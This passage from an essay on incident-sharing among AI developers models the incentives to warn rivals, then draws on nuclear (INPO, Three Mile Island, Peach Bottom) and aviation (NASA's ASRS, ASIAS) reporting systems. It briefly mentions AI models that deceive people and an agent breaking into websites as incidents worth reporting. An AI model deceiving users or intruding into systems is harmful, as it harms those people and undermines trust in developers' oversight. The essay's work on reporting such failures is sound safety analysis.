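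**Reporting duties.** If warning a rival obliges a developer to notify a regulator, c includes the cost of any investigation that follows. The developer can reduce this cost by describing a general weakness and omitting the event that revealed it, but the recipient then has less information to act on.

**Investors.** Anthropic went public in November 2026. If it privately warned rivals about a serious flaw while telling investors its models were safe, shareholders could use the warning against it in court. American rules also restrict what listed companies can tell investors and analysts privately, but they generally allow disclosure to someone who has promised confidentiality. A rival's employees could not lawfully trade Anthropic's shares on a secret warning likely to move the price.

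These duties do not rule out private sharing. Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft were all listed when they joined the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement in 2025. But these companies earn much of their money from other products, while Anthropic depends on its models, so a flaw in one is more likely to matter to its investors. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies that found share prices fell after companies announced security breaches, which gives a newly listed company another reason to worry that a private warning will become public.

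**Attackers.** Every additional recipient is another place a dangerous detail can leak from. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 a hacker intercepted documents from the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), an American government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, and posted details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product. The same year, a security company cut its ties with CERT because it believed the centre had passed the company's findings to potential competitors. A leak can thus raise c for every later warning, even those from companies it did not affect.

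**Reputation.** Customers who hear of a flaw may leave, even if other companies' models have it too. Gal-Or and Ghose point out that disclosure can also reassure customers that a company looks for problems and fixes them. Disclosure is more likely to reassure them if the company can announce the flaw and the repair together, so companies concerned about their reputation tend to delay warnings about problems they haven't yet solved.

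### Why would a rival believe it?

B may also suspect A's motives, because B knows that A gains if the warning makes B hesitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot check it. The standard analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that when the sender's interests differ somewhat from the recipient's, the sender can convey only a rough idea of what it knows. Its messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

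*Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky 2024), gives a standard example that can be adapted to an AI warning. Suppose developer A knows how long developer B should delay its next model, while B knows only that every length from 0 to 20 weeks is equally likely. A would like B to wait two weeks longer than the right delay. If B believed whatever exact figure A gave, A would add two weeks to the right one. B would expect this, so A's exact figures would not be credible.

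A can credibly tell B only whether the right delay is under or over six weeks. B then waits three weeks if it is under and 13 if it is over, the middle of each range. A gains nothing by lying. If the right delay is exactly six weeks, A wants B to wait eight, which is equally far from three and 13. If the right delay is shorter, A prefers that B wait three weeks, and if it is longer, 13. B could learn nothing from A's messages if A wanted it to wait at least five weeks longer than the right delay, or simply as long as possible.

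A large s therefore gives A a reason to warn B. It also gives B a reason to believe the warning, because A would suffer from an accident at B and so wants B to respond sensibly.

Even a biased sender can be believed when it compares two options. In another example from Wolitzky, a seller who only wants to make a sale can still be trusted to say which of two products is better, because the seller earns the same from either. In the same way, B might believe A about which of two equally slow safety checks to run first, even if it doubts A's view of how long to delay.

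Real warnings are often not cheap talk, because the sender has something to lose. A harms itself by admitting a flaw in its own model, and it loses B's trust if B later catches it in a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end is information that the recipient can verify, which the sender can withhold but cannot lie about. Three things would move a safety warning towards the verifiable end.

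The most useful is a test that B can repeat. A would send the prompts, the settings, the number of runs and the share in which its model failed. Suppose A's model fails 10% of the time. If B's model is equally prone to the flaw, 50 independent runs will reveal it with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

If B repeats A's test and finds nothing, A may still have told the truth, because the two models may differ. B can now decide what to do about its own model without relying on A's word. But a repeatable test doesn't reveal findings that A chose not to send.

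Access helps when the flaw depends on one particular model. A could let B's researchers question the model through a temporary account or read selected logs. This gives B convincing evidence but reveals more secrets, so it raises c. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but giving a rival access to an unreleased model that has just misbehaved is much more sensitive.

Outside confirmation can reveal less. A tester that both companies trust could examine A's logs and tell B only that the incident happened and how serious it was. Auditors may soon be able to do this. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,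 describes it as voluntary and adds that it covers board oversight. The audits would help rivals only if the companies let their auditors talk to rivals' safety teams.

A developer needs less confidence in a rival's warning when the warning is cheap to check. If, hypothetically, it cost B $20,000 to look for a flaw that could cause $10 million of damage, B should look if the chance that the warning is true and applies to its model is more than one in 500. A developer warned about test machines with internet access can check its own machines without asking why its rival mentioned the problem, but it needs stronger evidence before it delays a release for three months.

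### Designing a club

Companies can change these incentives by forming a club, which gives its members something useful and can exclude others. Its rules affect different parts of the model.

| Rule | What it changes in the model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Lower c, because members trust the recipients; higher b, because all members have something useful to share | Leaves out developers with weak safety teams, which may need warnings most |
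| Minimum contributions | Higher q, because a silent member stands out | Members may send trivial reports to meet the target |
| Tiered access | Lower c, because few people see the most sensitive details | Lower b for everyone on the lower tiers |
| Limits on use | Lower c, because rivals may not turn a warning into a better product | Hard to police; lower b if the limits are too strict |
| Expulsion | A larger future loss for a member caught withholding | The club loses that member's warnings and may leave it in danger |

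If members notice withholding one time in five (q = 0.2) and c is 10, d has to be at least 0.83. Limits on use that cut c to 8 would lower the required d to about 0.63, and so would raising q to 0.6. A club may find it easier to reduce what members lose by sharing than to triple its chance of catching those who withhold. If it could get c below 6, members would share without any threat.

Contribution counts are a crude way to raise q, because they show which members send few reports but not which are withholding incidents. Having an outsider check members' incident logs at random would work better. If a steward removes the senders' names before passing reports on, c falls, but members can no longer see who contributes. The steward can make up for this by keeping a confidential record of each member's reports.

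Gordon and colleagues suggest a financial remedy that changes s. The club would charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. In the example above, adding 4 to s would make A indifferent between sharing and withholding, even in a single round. But the club would have to measure members' losses and estimate how large they would have been with full sharing. This is hard to do for stolen data, and harder for the damage that an AI model's deception causes.

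The threat of expulsion deters withholding only if an expelled member would lose something valuable. The formula assumes that a member caught withholding loses everything the exchange offered. If it could still get half that value from public reports and newly hired staff, the required d would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief sets limits on use but mentions neither minimum contributions nor expulsion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says the forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the American nuclear industry's safety body.

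A member can lose more by being expelled from a larger club. If each of six members sends one warning a round to the other five, and each warning received is worth 8, a member gets 40 a round. With c and s unchanged and a one in five chance of detection, the required d drops to about 0.36. This assumes that the five warnings do not overlap and that c does not grow with the number of recipients. If having five recipients made both c and s five times as large, the advantage over a club of two would disappear.

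Much of the cost of a warning comes before anyone receives it, when staff write it and lawyers clear it. Sending it to one more developer might cost the sender only 2. By leaving that developer out, the sender saves 2 but forgoes the 6 it would have gained from preventing an accident there, and the excluded developer loses 8. Together, the two companies are worse off by 12, and the public bears any further harm from the accident.

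A club that sent everything to everyone, however, would have no benefit to withhold from members that contribute nothing. It could instead send every developer a short warning with a test to run, and give only members the transcripts, the methods and the chance to question the sender's researchers. For the most serious findings, s is larger than c, so members would want to warn even a developer they had expelled. They could not credibly threaten to withhold those warnings, but they would not need to, because each company already has enough reason of its own to send them.

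## How did American nuclear operators come to share their failures after Three Mile Island?

American nuclear operators run one of the strictest groups for sharing safety incidents, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They set it up in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Engineers elsewhere had recognised the danger more than a year before the accident, but nobody passed their warnings on to the people running the plant.

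### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve should have closed after letting off enough steam to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Because it stayed open, the system kept losing water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank where the operators read the level, so the system seemed too full and they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. After about 20 minutes, they stopped the leak by shutting a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the mistake had no serious consequences.

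On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was close to full power. The operators cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak went on for over two hours. They thought the valve had closed because they trusted a light that showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they were following their training.

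Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated what happened at Davis-Besse. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, suggested giving customers clearer instructions, but a colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly. Bert Dunn, a senior engineer, followed with a stronger memo in February 1978. He set out exact conditions for stopping the pumps, called the problem "a very serious matter" and sent copies to ten people. The staff of the President's Commission later reprinted the memo. Other Babcock & Wilcox staff worried that Dunn's instructions might overfill the system, and nobody settled the question before the accident.

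An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had identified the same danger. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to answer and told none of its customers. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it had built. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, raised the problem in January 1978, but the NRC did not warn the utilities either. The operator of Three Mile Island later sought $4 billion from the NRC for this failure to warn, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*.

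Even a clear warning might have got lost at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the reader in the training department often took several more months to read them. That department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also criticised the failure to study operating experience systematically. An effective remedy would therefore have to improve both how companies sent warnings and how plants received them.

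### How INPO passes on a failure

The accident damaged the whole industry, including utilities that had done nothing wrong. Public opposition grew, regulation tightened, and new plants became slower and more expensive to build. The utilities came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees used as the title of the main study of INPO.

INPO has about 300 employees and another 60 on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). When something unexpected happens at a plant, its staff send INPO a report. INPO's engineers screen the reports for events that could cause serious trouble elsewhere, work out the causes and send their analysis to every plant. For the most important events they add recommendations, and INPO's inspectors check on their next visit to each plant whether it has carried them out.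 Nothing published about the Frontier Model Forum's exchange mentions such a check, so an AI developer could apparently ignore a warning without anyone finding out.

The inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities. They watch operators at work, interview them and report their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO then grades the plant. In the 1980s, its grades ran from 1, the best, to 5. According to Rees, INPO's president used to show the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, naming each utility. An executive with a bad plant faced colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin them too.

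Insurance adds financial pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. The NRC can also shut a plant down, which INPO can't. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

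### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure from INPO for three years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a confidential letter to a committee of the utility's board. Austin, a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

| Date | What INPO did | How the company responded |
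|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the top two executives | Drew up an improvement plan in 1985 |
| December 1985 | Gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade | Reacted defensively, in Pate's view |
| April 1986 | Pate met the top two executives privately | Drew up a broader plan later that year |
| October 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Reorganised its nuclear management |
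| August 1987 | Told board members that the company's basic approach had not changed | The chief operating officer disputed the criticism |
| September 1987 | Gave the plant a 5 again | Announced another reorganisation |
| January 1988 | Wrote to the board and asked for the letter to go to outsiders | Forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted responsibility |

Pate called the April 1986 meeting after operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the reactor's control rods. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. INPO spotted this gap in training because it checked how each plant used lessons from other plants.

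But it was the NRC, not INPO, that shut the plant down, on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. By Pate's account, this was 27 months after INPO's first warning. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to the utility's managers without success. INPO had found many signs of poor discipline. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, the 1985 inspection listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. Yet INPO had raised the plant's grade less than six months before the shutdown.

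INPO also had trouble finding out what had happened. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The records contained allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

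Pate then asked the company to give his letter to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and to the NRC's leaders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for the claim that INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests that INPO acted more openly at Peach Bottom, since Pate told the board who should see it. Both of Philadelphia Electric's top executives left soon afterwards. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, and the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

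INPO had influence in this case because it could inform people who could punish the company. Under an arrangement from 1984, NEIL already received every INPO evaluation of the utility's reactors, so it presumably knew about the grade of 5 long before the shutdown. But management changed only after the plant had been idle for months and Pate had taken the matter to the board.

### How much safer did the plants become?

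American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. By the industry's own figures, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 it usually went a full year without an automatic shutdown. The reactors' capacity factor, their output as a share of what they would produce at constant full power, was about 56% in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

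No American plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious accidents were always rare. The Kemeny Commission counted just over 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident, and there have been roughly 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, the chance that the only such accident would fall in the first 400 is

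400/(400 + 4,500) ≈ 0.08.

The record therefore suggests that plants became safer, but it can't show who made them so.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed safety and performance. Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

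INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and operators gained experience. The capacity factor hardly changed in INPO's first five years, partly because plants had to shut down for repairs and alterations that the NRC required. Some of the later gains came when states opened their electricity markets to competition and specialised companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked those two changes to a 10% improvement in operating performance.

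The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence that INPO helped, because much of it came in the 1980s, before the market changes, and because plants could reduce shutdowns by copying one another's fixes. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the NRC was also pressing for fewer shutdowns.

### A corroded reactor and closed files

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure.

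The industry had known about this type of corrosion since the 1980s, and other plants had recently found cracks in the same kind of part. INPO's inspectors had visited Davis-Besse regularly without getting the problem fixed. An NRC task force later found that the plant's owner, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. So even regular peer inspections did not guarantee that a plant would act on what others had learned.

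Critics also object that INPO keeps its grades and reports secret. People living near Peach Bottom had no right to know in 1985 that the plant had received the lowest grade. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had given the agency on condition that they stay confidential. A federal appeals court sided with the NRC in 1992, ruling that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public, because companies might otherwise stop providing it.

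Secrecy makes it easier for a plant to admit mistakes to its peers, but it also lets the industry protect itself at the public's expense. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Because one plant's troubles could hurt every utility, the utilities had reason to be candid with each other but also to keep information from outsiders.

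An AI body could avoid part of this problem by publishing lessons without names and reporting how many members had acted on them.

### Would it work for AI developers?

INPO's founders hardly competed with one another. Each utility sold electricity mainly in its own region, at prices set by state officials, so a visiting engineer from another state could not use what he learned to take its customers. In the two-developer model, c was small. An OpenAI inspector who spent two weeks at Anthropic would, by contrast, learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Independent inspectors would reduce that danger, but they could not bring the same practical experience or peer pressure.

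Safety lessons also saved the utilities money directly. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant with seven a year would lose about $70 million. An AI developer also saves money if a warning prevents a break-in or a failed training run, but it may lose money if the warning leads it to delay a profitable model.

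In both industries, companies use similar enough technology to learn from each other's failures. American reactors came from only a few manufacturers, and AI models from different developers share many errors. But a reactor runs for decades, so a lesson about a valve stays useful even if it takes months to arrive, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. An AI version of INPO would have to send preliminary warnings within days and focus its slower reports on things that outlast a single model, such as training methods and test environments.

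The biggest difference may be how much the companies fear one another's accidents. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the utilities founded INPO because the Price-Anderson Act requires each of them to help pay for a major accident at any other's plant. That duty cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress added it in 1975 and the utilities did not create INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island had made the shared danger impossible to ignore.

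The AI industry has had no shock comparable to Three Mile Island. The break-ins of 2026 led to investigations and pauses, but Anthropic still sold shares to the public less than four months after disclosing its own. Developers that expect to survive a rival's accident, or even gain customers from it, have less reason than the utilities had to accept intrusive inspections. A catastrophe could change their minds, as Three Mile Island changed the utilities', but sharing warnings is meant to prevent catastrophes.

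*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes using the law to create a shared fate in advance. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. He would require leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer they jointly own. Each developer would then bear part of its competitors' losses, and so have a reason to want those competitors inspected. The insurer would spread good practice and pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. Trout also expects that a government mandate would protect this cooperation from antitrust claims.

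Other researchers share his interest in the nuclear example. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, and favours rules that make companies deal with new risks rather than complete a fixed list of procedures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear safety and finds the researchers generally optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks, including those for reporting incidents.

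Insurance may be too small to support the whole scheme. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and that the government provides a further layer above that. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than a shared insurer could pay. The insurer could still influence developers' conduct if they needed its cover to operate, as nuclear plants do, but without that requirement a rich developer could leave.

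Thomas also objects that no government agency supervises INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. He wants Congress to require developers to join an AI body that could fine them or suspend their models, with a new agency having the final say. Both this body and the standards authority that Stan describes are modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator. INPO protects candour better than that model does because it cannot fine its members. Peach Bottom shows that this protection has limits, because INPO will involve the NRC if a company refuses to improve. An AI body like INPO would need the backing of a regulator that could order a developer to stop.

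LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals that would let AI developers choose and pay the private organisations that certify them. An inspector who can lose a client by being strict has a reason to be lenient. INPO's members also pay for their inspections, but they can't switch to a more lenient inspector because INPO has no competitor, and an AI version would need the same monopoly.

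It would also have to attract newcomers, which INPO now finds difficult. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told him that start-ups tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not yet experienced its benefits. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

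## How does aviation get airlines and pilots to report near misses, and could a neutral body do the same for AI?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered this after landing and reported it to United's new safety programme. United warned all its own pilots, but the warning did not go outside the company, according to the magazine Aviation Safety.

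NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that airlines had no regular way to pass such details to one another. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), United had reported the near miss, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, said it did not know what to do with the information. The crash led to a confidential reporting system that now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

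### A steward that cannot punish

The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. It also employs the air traffic controllers and writes the procedures, so many reports would have been complaints about the FAA itself. In August 1975 it agreed to let NASA collect and process the reports. NASA had long researched aviation, could not punish pilots and had no stake in any airline. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

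In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he thought he had permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He briefly flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day, so he filed a report.

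FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report like his:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
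3. If anything is unclear, an analyst contacts the reporter. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, and both active and retired pilots.
4. NASA stamps the date on the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. The reporter now has proof of filing, and NASA has no name to reveal.
5. The analyst deletes everything else that could identify the people involved. Published reports call an airport "ZZZ", which has become a joke among pilots.
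6. NASA quickly passes urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can deal with them. Many of the remaining reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

The FAA is not allowed to use a report, or anything it learns from one, to take action against the reporter. It can still act if it learns of a violation another way, such as from radar. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, filed a report within 10 days, and had no violation on record from the previous five years. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. A pilot who suspects a controller noticed the mistake therefore has a strong personal reason to report it.

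In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Most of the work is therefore finding the few reports that need a quick response. Thirteen alerts concerned airports and their procedures, and eight concerned air traffic control. NASA can ask the responsible organisation to look into a hazard but cannot order it to fix anything.

### What the airlines pool

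Airlines also collect reports themselves. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots can admit mistakes to their own company without being punished. The airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review the reports together. Another programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), uses software to read the data recorders after ordinary flights and pick out events such as an unusually steep descent or a collision warning, so it does not depend on anyone choosing to report them.

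An airline can't tell from its own data whether its competitors share a problem it has found. So in October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines airlines' data with the government's. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, holds the airlines' data in a form that does not identify anyone. According to ASIAS's *About* page, the founders won the participants' trust by guaranteeing that sensitive information would be used only to improve safety. ASIAS's members now include 45 commercial airlines.

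An accident report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows who can see what:

| Programme | What it collects | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Reports from anyone in aviation | The public, without names |
| ASAP | Pilots' reports to their airlines | The airline and ASIAS |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program | Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
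| FOQA | Data from flight recorders | The airline and ASIAS; ASIAS members can request combined figures |
| Army safety system | Accidents and near misses in Army aircraft | The Army |

These limits apply even to accident investigators. When the NTSB investigated the accident in that report, ASIAS gave it only broad summaries of what pilots and controllers had said. Airlines share more because of this protection, but outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

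### The safety record

NASA has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the early development of collision warning systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) credits NASA's system with finding hazards that other sources had missed.

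The number of reports cannot show whether flying has become safer. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000 over two decades. This was probably because more people knew about the system and trusted it, since flying did not become ten times as dangerous. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

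The best-known figure for aviation's improvement comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of government and industry, which claims that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS can't have caused much of that decline because it started only in late 2007. The ASRS had already been running for 22 years when the decline began. The team worked mainly by studying past accidents and agreeing on fixes, and airlines were also buying newer aircraft and better warning equipment. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes ASIAS as a spinoff of the team's success.

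In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum credits ASIAS with dramatically improving safety since then, but she was writing for MITRE, which runs it. American airlines had so few fatal accidents in those years that their record can hardly show whether ASIAS helped. There is good evidence that these systems find hazards, but much weaker evidence of how many lives they save.

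### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter's route ran directly beneath the path of landing airliners. The danger had appeared in almost every kind of aviation safety data, as the NTSB's figures for close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport show.

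| Source | Period | Number | Per year, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Collision warnings in recorder data (FOQA) | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 1,330 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,680 |

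Many of the radar cases were routine, because controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by sight. But in 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 26 a year, while the ASRS received roughly one report a year. Voluntary reports describe near misses and explain why they happened, but they are a poor way to count them.

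In the last ASRS report before the Potomac midair collision, from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and suggested keeping landing aircraft and helicopters further apart. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a local working group had already recommended moving the helicopter traffic after a near-collision in 2013, but the FAA never moved it. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB blames the FAA for not analysing the available data sufficiently or acting on it in time.

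Averages also made the airport look safe. For every 10,000 flights, aircraft there received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid another aircraft, compared with 21.7 nationally. The FAA had data on how close aircraft came to each other, but did not routinely combine it to look for patterns.

The Army knew even less, because it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters and its near-miss database contained no events near the airport. Yet about half of the flights on the part of the route where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

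People reported the hazard and machines recorded it, but the organisation that could have moved the route did not act. A steward for AI would need to send out warnings and also find out whether anyone had responded to them.

### Who could hold the trust for AI?

Wei and Heim call the ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a non-regulatory body. But they doubt that it would work for AI, where developers compete hard and labour unions, which help run some of the airline programmes, barely exist. A trusted body is also not enough if companies see little benefit in reporting to it. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

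There are four plausible candidates to run an AI version.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Already has a confidential channel and legal terms | Answers to six of the companies whose failures it would collect |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Wide membership, including AI users and security companies | Its parent alliance started without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
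| A federal agency that does not regulate AI | Closest to NASA's position | Staff may fear that the White House will see their reports |
| A non-profit under government contract | Can stand apart from both developers and regulators | Needs a law to protect its files and steady funding |

It has become harder for a federal body to run a confidential reporting system. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A federal body would have to convince engineers that it could keep their confidential reports from officials demanding disclosure.

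MITRE's experience makes the contracted non-profit the most promising option. MITRE says it helped the government launch a partnership against healthcare fraud in 2012, modeled on ASIAS. Competing private health insurers send data to a trusted third party for analysis. But insurers all lose money to fraud, so they have a clearer common interest in reporting it than AI developers have in admitting that their models deceive people.

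Developers and outside experts could sit on an advisory committee, as airlines and unions do for the ASRS. FAA's *NASA Reporting* cites that committee as a major reason for the system's success, because its members helped design the programme from the beginning. Members of the AI committee should not be able to see raw reports or veto what the steward publishes.

### Hiding the source in a small industry

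An airline pilot's report becomes hard to trace once NASA removes the airline, the airport and the date. Removing a developer's name from an AI report does much less to hide the developer's identity, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a model's writing style, tools or way of reasoning may reveal who made it.

Suppose a warning describes a habit that appears in 90% of such incidents at one company and in 10% at each of the others. If six developers were equally likely to have sent it, a reader who knows about the habit can put the chance that it came from that company at

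0.9/(0.9 + 5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64.

Among 45 airlines, an equally revealing clue would give only

0.9/(0.9 + 44 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17.

Sending rivals a test to repeat can also expose the sender, because anyone can run it on every public model and see which one fails. The steward could run it on those models first. If models from several companies fail, the test doesn't identify the sender, and the steward can circulate it. If only the sender's model fails, rivals need the exact test less, and a general description may be enough until someone else reports the same problem.

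The steward could also combine similar reports from several companies before publishing. This protects the senders better but takes time, so it suits slow trends but not urgent cases, such as an agent that is currently breaking into websites. In urgent cases, the steward should admit that rivals may guess the source. It can still protect the company by limiting what recipients may do with the information, as ASIAS does for airlines.

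The engineer needs stronger protection than the company. Perhaps only five people worked on a particular training run, and their manager may recognise the event immediately. The steward should return the engineer's contact information without keeping a copy, as NASA does, and change details that only the team would know.

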